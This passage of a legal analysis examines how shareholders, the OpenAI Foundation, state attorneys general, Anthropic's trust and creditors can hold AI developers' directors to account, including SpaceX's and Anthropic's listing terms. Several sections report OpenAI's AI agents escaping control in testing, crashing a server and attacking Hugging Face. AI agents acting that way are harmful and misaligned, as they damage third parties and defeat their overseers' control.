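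The second group consists almost entirely of listed companies. Davis thinks shareholders of closely held firms do better partly because it is usually the shareholder, not a lawyer, who wants to sue, and partly because self-dealing is hard to defend early in a case. OpenAI, which is worth $1.25 trillion and has thousands of employee shareholders, would fit badly in either group. Davis had trouble placing a few unlisted firms that had too many outside investors to call closely held, and OpenAI is much more unusual than those firms.

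Neither count is complete. Erickson (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom*, found that shareholders file most derivative suits in federal court. The study covered 182 federal suits from the year beginning July 2005, nearly half of them for companies incorporated outside Delaware. Very few ended with a meaningful payment to the company. More often the company agreed to change how it was run, for example by adding independent directors. A shareholder who cares about AI safety might prefer such changes to money, though Erickson doubts that many of them do much good.

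The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 published trial-court opinions since *Marchand* on whether to dismiss an oversight claim. The claims survived in four of the first nine, which were decided by August 2020. All four concerned listed businesses, although Foley had predicted that *Marchand* would make life harder for the boards of private companies. The businesses were a drug developer, a pipeline operator, a vehicle maker and the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen.

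*Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) reviews every Delaware oversight decision since the doctrine began. It concludes that the doctrine has changed boards' habits but that judges rarely hold anyone liable. If this is right, directors may be behaving better because they overestimate their risk of liability. The same could happen at a private company, as long as its lawyers give the same warnings.

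### No decided case about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 14 May 2026) said that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk, and no later decision appears to have changed that. The T-Mobile case involved data for machine learning, but Jenna Harper's complaint was about a hack. Tesla shareholders' claims over xAI ended before any judge considered them.

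The CLS Blue Sky Blog's list of legal news for autumn 2026 includes other AI-related litigation: a surge in securities suits and, in November, a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI. Shareholders bring securities suits over what a company told its investors, to recover their own losses. The Meta case appears to be about how the company finances its AI, not whether its directors are watching for danger.

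### Why there may be no suits

A shortage of plaintiffs can't be the whole explanation. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all develop AI models, and pension funds own large amounts of stock in all three. If a lack of willing shareholders were the only obstacle, a court would probably have decided an oversight case involving one of these companies by now.

The time these suits take may explain much of the lack of decisions involving AI companies so far. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on Blue Bell about four years after the outbreak and on Otto nearly four years after Uber's board approved the purchase. The second Boeing suit was dismissed two years and seven months after the accident. At that pace, a suit over a mid-2025 disaster at an AI company might not be decided until 2028.

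The company must also have suffered losses. A model that frightens its own developers costs the company nothing until somebody is hurt or a regulator steps in, and even then the cost may be small relative to its revenue. But at least one private developer has had a large loss. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is six times what the Otto affair cost Uber. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so a shareholder could have argued that the company broke the law.

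No derivative suit over the payment seems to have followed. Part of the reason may be that few shareholders could have sued. Anthropic downloaded most of the books in 2021 and 2022, before Amazon had invested, so only the founders and other early holders would have had standing. The usual three-year time limit could have barred even their claims. They had also done very well. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month of the settlement, and the payment was less than 1% of that. The claim might also have been weak, because a court would find carelessness at most unless the directors knew about the downloads and understood that they were illegal.

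Claims about the dangers of AI itself would often be weaker still. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that the law sets minimum requirements for boards in some areas. A listed company's audit committee, for instance, must have a charter and independent members. The rules on AI are much patchier. Directors therefore can't be sure how much oversight is enough, but shareholders also have trouble naming a rule that the directors let the company break.

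Many of the worst fears about AI concern what other people might do with it, such as designing a weapon or attacking a hospital's computers, and oversight claims are poorly suited to such misuse. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* reports that in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, the Court of Chancery explained that the oversight duty is mainly about a company's own compliance, not about detecting misconduct by third parties. B. Riley had invested in another company whose head was later accused of wrongdoing. An AI developer's directors would argue that they were no more responsible for a criminal who misused their model than B. Riley's directors were for that person. The shareholder would have to show that the developer had broken its own legal duties, perhaps by ignoring the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

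Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If weak claims are the main problem, shareholders should be filing suits and losing them, as they did at Boeing. They might also demand board minutes, read them and give up. Demands for records are usually private, but they become visible when a company refuses and the shareholder goes to court. Thompson and Thomas counted 66 such cases in the two years they studied, compared with 83 derivative disputes. Several records cases against OpenAI with no derivative suits afterwards would suggest that shareholders were willing to sue but hadn't found much to support a claim.

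If the problem is that companies haven't lost enough money, suits should start soon after the first very expensive accident, at private and listed developers alike. If the problem is a shortage of plaintiffs at private developers, suits should start soon only at listed ones. Suppose OpenAI and Alphabet each paid $2 billion because their models helped cause the same kind of accident, and both boards had received similar warnings. If pension funds sued Alphabet's directors within weeks and nobody had sued OpenAI's three years later, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything except who owned the shares.

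## Who else can hold the directors to account

If no shareholder sues OpenAI's directors, the OpenAI Foundation can still replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It has this power through Class N shares, which only it holds, and it doesn't have to prove bad faith or a loss to a judge first.

### How the foundation could act

The foundation owns more than a fifth of the company, so it could bring a derivative suit, including a balancing claim. More simply, it could replace the board, and the new directors could then vote for the company to sue the old ones. The demand requirement wouldn't apply because the company would be bringing its own claim.

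It would be hard to get the foundation's board to vote to sue. Nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the reorganisation. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A majority is six, so even if Kolter and Christiano both wanted to sue, they would need four votes from people who might become defendants.

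A single director of OpenAI's nonprofit might be able to sue alone. Fried and Reiter note that under OpenAI's 2017 certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit's directors are also its members. Delaware treats members of a nonprofit corporation much as it treats stockholders. If the certificate still has that term, Kolter or Christiano could try to bring a derivative suit on the foundation's behalf, which Richard Schoon could not do for Troy Corporation. Nobody seems to have tried this at OpenAI.

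The foundation can also act before harm occurs. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it. Kolter, who chairs the committee, can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. A shareholder using section 220 would get much less. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the reorganisation, Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays and had caused others by requesting more data. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

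But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee probably had the power to intervene if it heard about this. If it didn't hear, a shareholder would want to know whether staff had any reliable way to tell the directors.

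### The ban on considering profit

Unusually, OpenAI's charter requires the directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

This rule could help a small shareholder. Normally she would need about $25 billion in stock to challenge a lawful decision to release a dangerous model, because that is a balancing claim. But if the minutes showed that the directors had released the model to meet a revenue target, she could argue that they had knowingly broken the charter, which would be bad faith at any Delaware corporation. She could add that she wasn't asking a judge to enforce a balance, because the charter forbids balancing.

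The directors would argue that the 2% minimum should still apply because the charter presents the rule as the result of the board's own balancing. No court appears to have decided this. The stockholder would also have to show a loss to the company and get past the demand requirement.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

The rule is in the charter because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it. OpenAI had originally planned to reduce the nonprofit to a minority shareholder without control. It changed the plan after talks with both officials, who then agreed not to object to the reorganisation if OpenAI met their conditions.

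State attorneys general have a role because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the foundation in control, give its safety committee a veto, and publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, at the foundation's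 expense. The San Francisco Superior Court decides any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would presumably order OpenAI to do what it had promised. Such an order could be hard to enforce from outside the company because OpenAI has not publicly defined a "safety and security" decision. The contract that gives the committee its veto is also not public, though the attorney general was due to receive a copy.

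Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could also sue the foundation's directors for breaching their duties to the charity. If they knew that the company was ignoring serious warnings about its models and did nothing, her case would resemble an oversight claim, except that she would be enforcing duties to the foundation instead of the company. She would not need to own shares or get past the demand requirement. Most of the defendants would be people a shareholder of the company would also sue.

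Neither attorney general appears to have brought a case like this. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the mission. They cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita's view that attorneys general's offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well. Fried also told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the terms if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

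### California sues over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, but under different laws. His suit, filed on 16 November 2026 against the company and the foundation, concerns the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

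In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. Counted that way, a million misled users would bring the total to $5 billion.

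The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no directors, but it lists 100 unnamed defendants, the usual way in California to leave room to add people later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. To win an oversight claim, a shareholder would have to show that the directors themselves had ignored the signs, not just missed them.

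His lawsuit could still help such a shareholder. A large penalty would be a loss that the company could try to recover from its directors, and the evidence might show what the directors knew. But the lawsuit also makes the foundation less likely to sue, because the foundation and the company are now defending the same case.

### The investigation by 42 states

On 11 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company the next day, asking for records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps people using its products, health data, the treatment of children and older people, its models and its internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The attorneys general do not appear to have announced any result.

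This investigation is mainly about how OpenAI treats its users. It could lead to a settlement that changes ChatGPT without anyone asking whether the board ignored a warning. Executives can face such claims too. Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to users, the Associated Press reported on 1 June.

An attorney general can demand documents without owning shares or meeting the requirements of section 220. But a company can resist a subpoena too. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

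### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also dismiss directors. In spring 2026 it appointed four of Anthropic's seven directors and could remove those four at any time, according to Fried and Reiter. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. There is no public sign that they have ever removed a director.

The Trust is weaker than the foundation in several ways. It has no veto over model releases, and Anthropic had to give it only five days' notice of certain major deals. Before the listing, some decisions needed either the votes of five of the seven directors or the consent of a director chosen by investors, so the Trust's four appointees could not always act alone. The Trust may also lack standing to bring a derivative suit. Its terms do not require it to put safety first. Its purposes match the company's,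 so the trustees may weigh the mission against profit.

If the trustees neglected their job, some of Anthropic's stockholders could take them to court. The lawyers who advised on the Trust wrote that a group of stockholders can enforce it if they have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, but did not say how much or how long. This requirement probably favours the founders, Amazon, Google and early venture funds, who have little reason to demand stricter trustees.

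No one can act for the public as Jennings can at OpenAI. The Trust is legally a "noncharitable purpose trust", which means it serves a purpose instead of named people but isn't a charity. The powers the attorneys general have over charities therefore probably don't cover it.

A large enough majority of stockholders can also rewrite the Trust without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The co-founders' special voting share may affect who could assemble that majority.

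### Are mission guardians the answer?

Fried and Reiter call the foundation's directors and the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission. A company can reward directors for making a profit, but it can't easily measure how much good they have done for humanity, so guardians have no financial incentive to do the job well. It is also hard for anyone to replace them if they do it badly.

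The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the directors' wishes.

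The other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board tried and failed to fire Altman in 2023. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and researchers known for caring about safety later founded rival companies. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because guardians who know investors can dismiss them will probably avoid extreme decisions. They doubt investors would use the kill switch when humanity really was in danger, partly because of the public criticism they would face.

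Two failures are not many, and the one at OpenAI also supports the opposite conclusion, that the guardians were too weak. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in Fortune that the board lost because Microsoft and the staff had more power than it did. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors might have fired Altman for reasons unrelated to safety. The safety committee's two delays show that guardians can slow a company down without a crisis, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how important those delays were.

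Not For Private Gain reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Fried and Reiter, and calls for the foundation to have its own oversight staff and more directors who don't sit on the company's board. Gadinis proposes that courts check whether a board set its safety policies through a proper process, with expert advice and written reasons. Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) suggests that governments could place observers inside AI companies or hold special shares with a say in major decisions.

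Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that guardians answer to almost nobody, but a kill switch would make them answer only to investors. It would discourage a trustee from shutting down a profitable product for a bad reason, but would do nothing about a trustee who let directors ignore a danger while the share price was rising. Government observers would deal with that second problem better, if the government acted on what they learned.

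### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars when it was a charity. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others in federal court, arguing that they had diverted charitable assets to private gain. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the reorganisation. Musk sued as a donor rather than as a shareholder, so this was not a derivative suit.

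On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Other outsiders can infer little about their own chances from the fact that Musk got to trial, because he could point to his own donations and to what he said the founders had promised him. Someone who had only used ChatGPT, or who feared what OpenAI might build next, could not make that argument and would normally have to rely on an attorney general.

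The trial produced testimony that others can use, including Kolter's account of the safety committee's delays and Taylor's description of the foundation. A future derivative plaintiff could quote it, as Lenza McElrath quoted testimony from Google's lawsuit against Uber.

### Investors' own fraud claims

Investors can sue for their own losses if a company lied to them when they bought its shares. SoftBank brought such a suit after investing in IRL. Federal securities law covers private sales as well as listed shares, so it applies to OpenAI's current funding round.

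Suppose OpenAI told a buyer of its shares that it had lost control of its agents 27 times when it knew the true number was over 80. If the truth came out and her shares lost a third of their value, she could sue the company and any director who knowingly made the false statement. She would have to show that she relied on the number and that the lie caused her loss.

Directors who ignored a danger but told investors the truth about it would not be liable under this kind of claim. An employee who had simply kept her shares could not bring one, because the main federal rule protects only people who bought or sold. If OpenAI paid the damages, its other shareholders would bear much of the cost.

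### Creditors and bankruptcy trustees

If an AI developer failed, control of its legal claims could pass to people with no reason to protect the directors. A bankruptcy trustee can bring the company's own oversight claim, as the administrator of Teligent's bankruptcy plan did. Bankruptcy law gives the trustee at least two years to sue over any claim that had not expired when the bankruptcy began.

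Managers usually stay in charge at the start of a large American bankruptcy, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. The creditors may have to ask the court for permission to bring the company's claim against its directors, or negotiate a plan that gives it to someone independent.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007) that creditors can bring a derivative suit once the company is insolvent, but not when it is only close to insolvency. They don't have to wait for a bankruptcy.

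Insolvency could make some reluctant shareholders willing to sue. Microsoft has good reasons not to sue OpenAI's directors while it is selling the company cloud computing. If OpenAI became insolvent with billions in unpaid bills, Microsoft would have no future sales to protect and would want to recover the money. But OpenAI is so valuable that it would probably take an enormous accident or a collapse in its funding to put creditors in this position.

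### Compared with a derivative suit

| Who acts | Information | Speed | Remedy | Consequences for directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative plaintiff | Mostly board minutes before suing | Usually years | Money for the company, or changes in how it is run | Possible damages, though insurers usually pay |
| OpenAI Foundation | Almost everything the company's board receives | Days | New directors, or a halt to a release | Loss of their seats; the new board could sue them |
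| Attorney general supervising a charity | Regular meetings and reports | Months to years | Orders to follow the agreement or protect the mission | Possible claims against the foundation's directors |
| Attorney general enforcing consumer law | Subpoenas | Months to sue, often years to finish | Orders, penalties and repayment | Usually none, unless the state sues them personally |
| Anthropic's Trust | Depends largely on what Anthropic shares | Days | New directors in the seats it fills | Loss of their seats |
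| Defrauded investor | What the company told her, then documents from the lawsuit | Usually years | Money for herself | Damages if they lied |
| Bankruptcy trustee | The company's own files | Usually years | Money for creditors | Possible damages for ignoring risks |

The foundation is the best informed and could act fastest. OpenAI's board fired Altman in a single video call in 2023, though it reversed the decision within a week. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

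An attorney general can also get a more useful remedy. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta wins a case against OpenAI, a judge could order the company to test its models more safely. Bonta doesn't have to wait for the company to lose money before he sues.

When a company pays a penalty, the money comes from its shareholders, not its directors. Normally, only a derivative plaintiff, the company itself, its creditors or a bankruptcy trustee can make directors compensate the company for ignoring a danger. While OpenAI is solvent, its directors would have more reason to worry about the foundation dismissing them, but most of the people who would vote on that also sit on OpenAI's board.

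## What changed when SpaceX and Anthropic went public

Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors, because anyone can now buy the shares. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, it made derivative suits almost impossible. Bylaws that took effect with the offering bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold about $53 billion of its stock.

### The 3% minimum in Texas

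Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in May 2025 to attract companies from other states. The act changed the rule on who can bring a derivative suit. FindLaw's *Standing to Bring Proceeding* reproduces the rule, which requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the wrong and to fairly represent the corporation's interests, as in Delaware. The act also lets a corporation require the plaintiff to hold a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3% of its shares. Any listed corporation can set this minimum, but a private one must have at least 500 shareholders and opt in to a related part of the act.

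SpaceX set the minimum holding at the full 3%. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026) valued that stake at about $53 billion, based on the offer price of $135, which is roughly 393 million shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings, but SpaceX offered only 556 million shares to the public. To reach the minimum using only those shares, the owners of 71% of them would have to join the same suit. A pension fund with $1 billion of the stock would need 52 others with equal holdings. The dollar value of the minimum moves with the share price. The price peaked at $225.64 on 16 June, according to The National Law Review (2026), when 3% was worth about $89 billion.

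An engineer with one SpaceX share could apparently have sued the directors in May 2026 and lost that right in June. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* quotes a letter to SpaceX from the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, which says that probably only Elon Musk could meet the minimum shareholding needed to sue. (Deminor pays for investors' lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings.) Musk is also the person other shareholders would most likely want to sue. Google may hold enough shares too, since it and the fund manager Fidelity bought just under 10% of SpaceX in 2015. But Google's AI models compete with xAI's, so SpaceX's directors could argue that Google would not represent the company fairly.

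Texas law also makes these suits harder to bring and to win. Every derivative plaintiff must first ask the board to sue, even if asking would be futile. While the board looks into her claim, the company can ask a court to rule that the directors reviewing it are independent. If the court does, she needs new facts to challenge them. She may have few facts because the same act narrowed shareholders' inspection rights, as The Texas Lawbook notes.

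The shareholder must then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. If Tarn were a Texas corporation, Ruth Adler could still argue that its directors knew the model was exceeding the legal limit for chlorine. A shareholder would have a much harder case if the directors had ignored a danger that broke no law.

The minimum probably also blocks a double derivative suit, in which a SpaceX shareholder would bring xAI's claim against xAI's directors. The bylaw covers suits brought on SpaceX's behalf, and the shareholder could sue only by using SpaceX's power as xAI's owner. She could still argue that the bylaw doesn't apply because the claim belongs to xAI.

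### Southwest Airlines and the first ruling

In March 2026 a federal judge enforced a 3% minimum shareholding for derivative suits for the first time. Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of about 491 million shares in Southwest Airlines, a Texas corporation, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). (Gibson Dunn also advised SpaceX on its listing.) He objected when Southwest, under pressure from the activist fund Elliott, stopped letting passengers check bags for free.

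Gusinsky sent Southwest's board a demand letter in April 2025. Texas's governor signed the new law on 14 May, Southwest adopted the 3% minimum two days later, and Gusinsky sued on 10 July, according to The Texas Lawbook. Because he sued after Southwest adopted the minimum, he needed about 14.7 million shares.

Gusinsky argued that Southwest could not apply the bylaw to a complaint he had already made. A&O Shearman's *Texas court upholds first SB 29 shareholding threshold bylaw* (2026) explains that the judge disagreed because the statute lets a company apply a minimum it adopted before the shareholder sued. The Texas constitution forbids retroactive laws, but the judge found that this law took nothing from Gusinsky, partly because a derivative claim belongs to the corporation. He also treated the bylaws as a contract between the company and its shareholders.

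Gusinsky also argued that the directors breached their duties by adopting the ownership minimum to protect themselves. As Sidley explains, the judge held that directors owe those duties to the corporation, so Gusinsky could not use this claim to avoid the minimum. A shareholder who thinks a board adopted the rule in bad faith therefore needs to own 3% of the company to sue over it.

This is one decision by a federal trial judge, and Texas's own courts don't have to follow it. SpaceX told investors that further challenges were possible. However, people who bought SpaceX shares in the offering have a weaker complaint than Gusinsky's, because the company had disclosed the minimum before they paid. Employees who already owned shares are in a position closer to his.

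### SpaceX's rules on courts and arbitration

SpaceX's bylaws also control where and how shareholders can sue. Almost every dispute has to go to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024. If a court makes a final ruling refusing to send a case there, the case goes to private arbitration. If arbitration is impossible, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, as a last resort, to the state courts of Harris County.

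Whichever route the case takes, SpaceX shareholders cannot bring a class action, in which one investor sues for everyone who lost money in the same way. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) contrasts this with consumer contracts, which usually ban class actions only as part of an agreement to arbitrate. SpaceX's ban does not cover derivative suits.

| Term | Derivative suit for neglecting safety | Investor's claim that SpaceX misled her |
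| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% minimum | Applies | Does not apply |
| Texas Business Court first | Applies | Applies, but federal law probably keeps the main fraud claims out |
| Arbitration | Unlikely, because the Business Court can hear the case | Likely for the main fraud claims |
| Ban on class actions | Does not apply | Applies |
| No jury | Applies | Applies |

The arbitration terms are mainly about securities fraud. In Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law against securities fraud. When a shareholder brings such a claim, the Business Court will probably have to turn it away, and it will go to arbitration, where federal law strongly supports bans on class actions. Manesh thinks SpaceX designed the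 bylaws to produce this result. SpaceX says the Business Court can hear these claims, but concedes that no court has tested this.

An investor who lost $5,000 would have to pay for all of this herself, and few people would spend that much to recover $5,000. According to Deminor, each shareholder pays half of the arbitration fees in her own case, and if more than three shareholders bring similar claims to arbitration within three years, all but the first have to wait.

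For someone who wants to sue over safety, the 3% minimum matters far more than arbitration. But the ban on class actions could still hurt her indirectly, because investors' fraud suits often uncover emails and testimony that a derivative plaintiff can use. SpaceX's rules require arbitrators to record the hearing and give reasons for their decision, but arbitration normally takes place in private.

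### The SEC's change of policy and the objections

For decades the SEC in effect stopped companies from going public with terms that forced shareholders to arbitrate. It reversed that policy on 17 September 2025, without asking for public comment. Of the more than 330 companies that went public over the following year, only SpaceX included such terms, according to *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Chief Investment Officer. The piece suggests that companies consider the terms risky and bad for business.

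Another likely reason is that many of these companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law is less clear. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that a Delaware company can require shareholders to arbitrate federal securities claims. Other lawyers think a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation law prevents this, because shareholders must still be able to bring their claims in at least one court in the state. A company that adopted such a requirement would probably have to pay to defend it in a test case.

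The pension officials objected that arbitration would end class actions at SpaceX and stop judges from developing the law through public decisions. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, also wrote to SpaceX to object to its governance (CII, 2026). The council wants every share to carry one vote. Musk was due to have about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the listing.

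Manesh points out that SpaceX's bylaws let a court review an arbitrator's decision as fully as it would review a Texas trial judge's, although a critic told Fortune (2026) that arbitration removes the right to appeal. The US Supreme Court has ruled that parties can't agree to such a broad review under federal arbitration law, so SpaceX chose Texas arbitration law, which allows it. But only a federal court can hear the underlying fraud claims, and it may apply federal arbitration law instead. If it does, the critic will be right, because the broad review won't be available.

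SpaceX's terms may also have created new disputes. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026) reported that lawyers were sure someone would challenge the terms in court and thought SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. They disagreed about whether the Business Court would favour executives. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026), written for people who insure directors, warns that shareholders might sue over the decision to adopt the terms. After the Southwest decision, they would probably need to own 3% of the company to do so.

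### Anthropic's $2 million minimum

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware does not appear to have a law like the one in Texas, so someone with a single share can still bring an oversight claim. Section 115 of Delaware's corporation law also forbids any charter or bylaw term that keeps suits over directors' duties, including derivative suits, out of the state's courts. Anthropic can require shareholders to bring these suits in Delaware, but it can't send them all to arbitration.

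Listing made balancing claims much easier to bring, because the minimum holding fell from 2% of the shares to $2 million in stock. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a shareholder needs 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million minimum. A 2% stake would be about 266 million shares worth $22 billion, more than any co-founder owns.

The law measures the $2 million on the day the shareholders sue. If a scandal halved the price to $41.50, they would need more shares, 48,193, just when people are most likely to want to sue. The requirement would still be easy to meet, because 41 people with 1,200 shares each could combine their holdings.

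The change also helps people who bought their shares long before the listing. Suppose an Anthropic engineer has owned 30,000 shares since 2024, and in March 2026 the board lawfully released a model that she thought was too dangerous. In October 2026 she owned far less than 2% of the company and could not bring a balancing claim. After the listing, her shares were worth about $2.5 million at the offer price, so she could sue over the same decision. She would probably lose, because the law protects informed directors without a conflict of interest. But a judge could no longer dismiss her case for owning too little stock.

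### The founders' Class F share

Listing gave the public very little say over who runs Anthropic. The co-founders' Class F share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose, however many shares Anthropic issues later.

Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The Class F share does not stop anyone from suing, but a shareholder who can't vote out a careless director has fewer alternatives to a lawsuit.

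It could also matter when a shareholder tries to disqualify half the board from deciding whether the company should sue. If she sued Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic would answer that the Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, she could argue that the Trust's directors also depend on the founders' goodwill. Delaware judges, however, don't normally treat a director as dependent on a controlling shareholder just because that shareholder elected him.

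Nasdaq counts both Anthropic and SpaceX as controlled companies, which don't need a majority of independent directors. SpaceX said it would use some of the exemptions for controlled companies. A board with fewer independent directors is easier to disqualify, so using the independence exemption could make a derivative suit at a Delaware company more likely to succeed. At SpaceX, the 3% minimum would normally end the case before the board's independence mattered.

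### Warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. According to Law360, they include "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also discloses its directors' balancing duty on the statement's cover. An investor who later complained that the board had sacrificed profit for safety would find it hard to claim surprise.

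Companies write these warnings largely to protect themselves from fraud suits, since a buyer can't easily claim that a company hid a danger it disclosed. The same warnings could help a shareholder who brings an oversight claim. Most of a company's directors have to sign its registration statement, so Anthropic's board could hardly deny that the safety of its models is as "mission critical" as food safety was at Blue Bell. But a general warning does not prove that the directors ignored any particular problem.

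Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. If he is right, the prospectus would be less useful to a shareholder suing over safety than its long warnings suggest.

### Conduct before the listing

People who bought shares at either listing generally can't bring a derivative suit over anything the directors did before it. The events in the timeline below are hypothetical, except for the listing.

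| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's directors read a warning that a model breaks a safety law and ignore it |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares start trading, and a pension fund buys $50 million of them |
| February 2027 | The model causes an accident, Anthropic pays out $3 billion and its share price drops |
| April 2027 | A law firm offers to represent the pension fund |
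| March 2029 | The usual three-year time limit for suing over the March 2026 decision runs out |

The pension fund is the kind of plaintiff that private companies lack, but it bought its shares eight months after the directors ignored the warning. It could sue over the warning only if the directors kept ignoring it after 19 November, and only over that later period.

Only those who already had shares in March 2026, such as the founders, employees, venture funds, Amazon and Google, could sue over what happened then. They have the same reasons not to sue as they did before the listing. Some will also sell all their shares now that they can, which ends their right to sue. Venture funds often hand their shares in a newly listed company to their own investors, including pension funds. That probably doesn't count as a transfer by operation of law, so a pension fund that got shares this way would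 be no more able to sue than one that bought them on the market.

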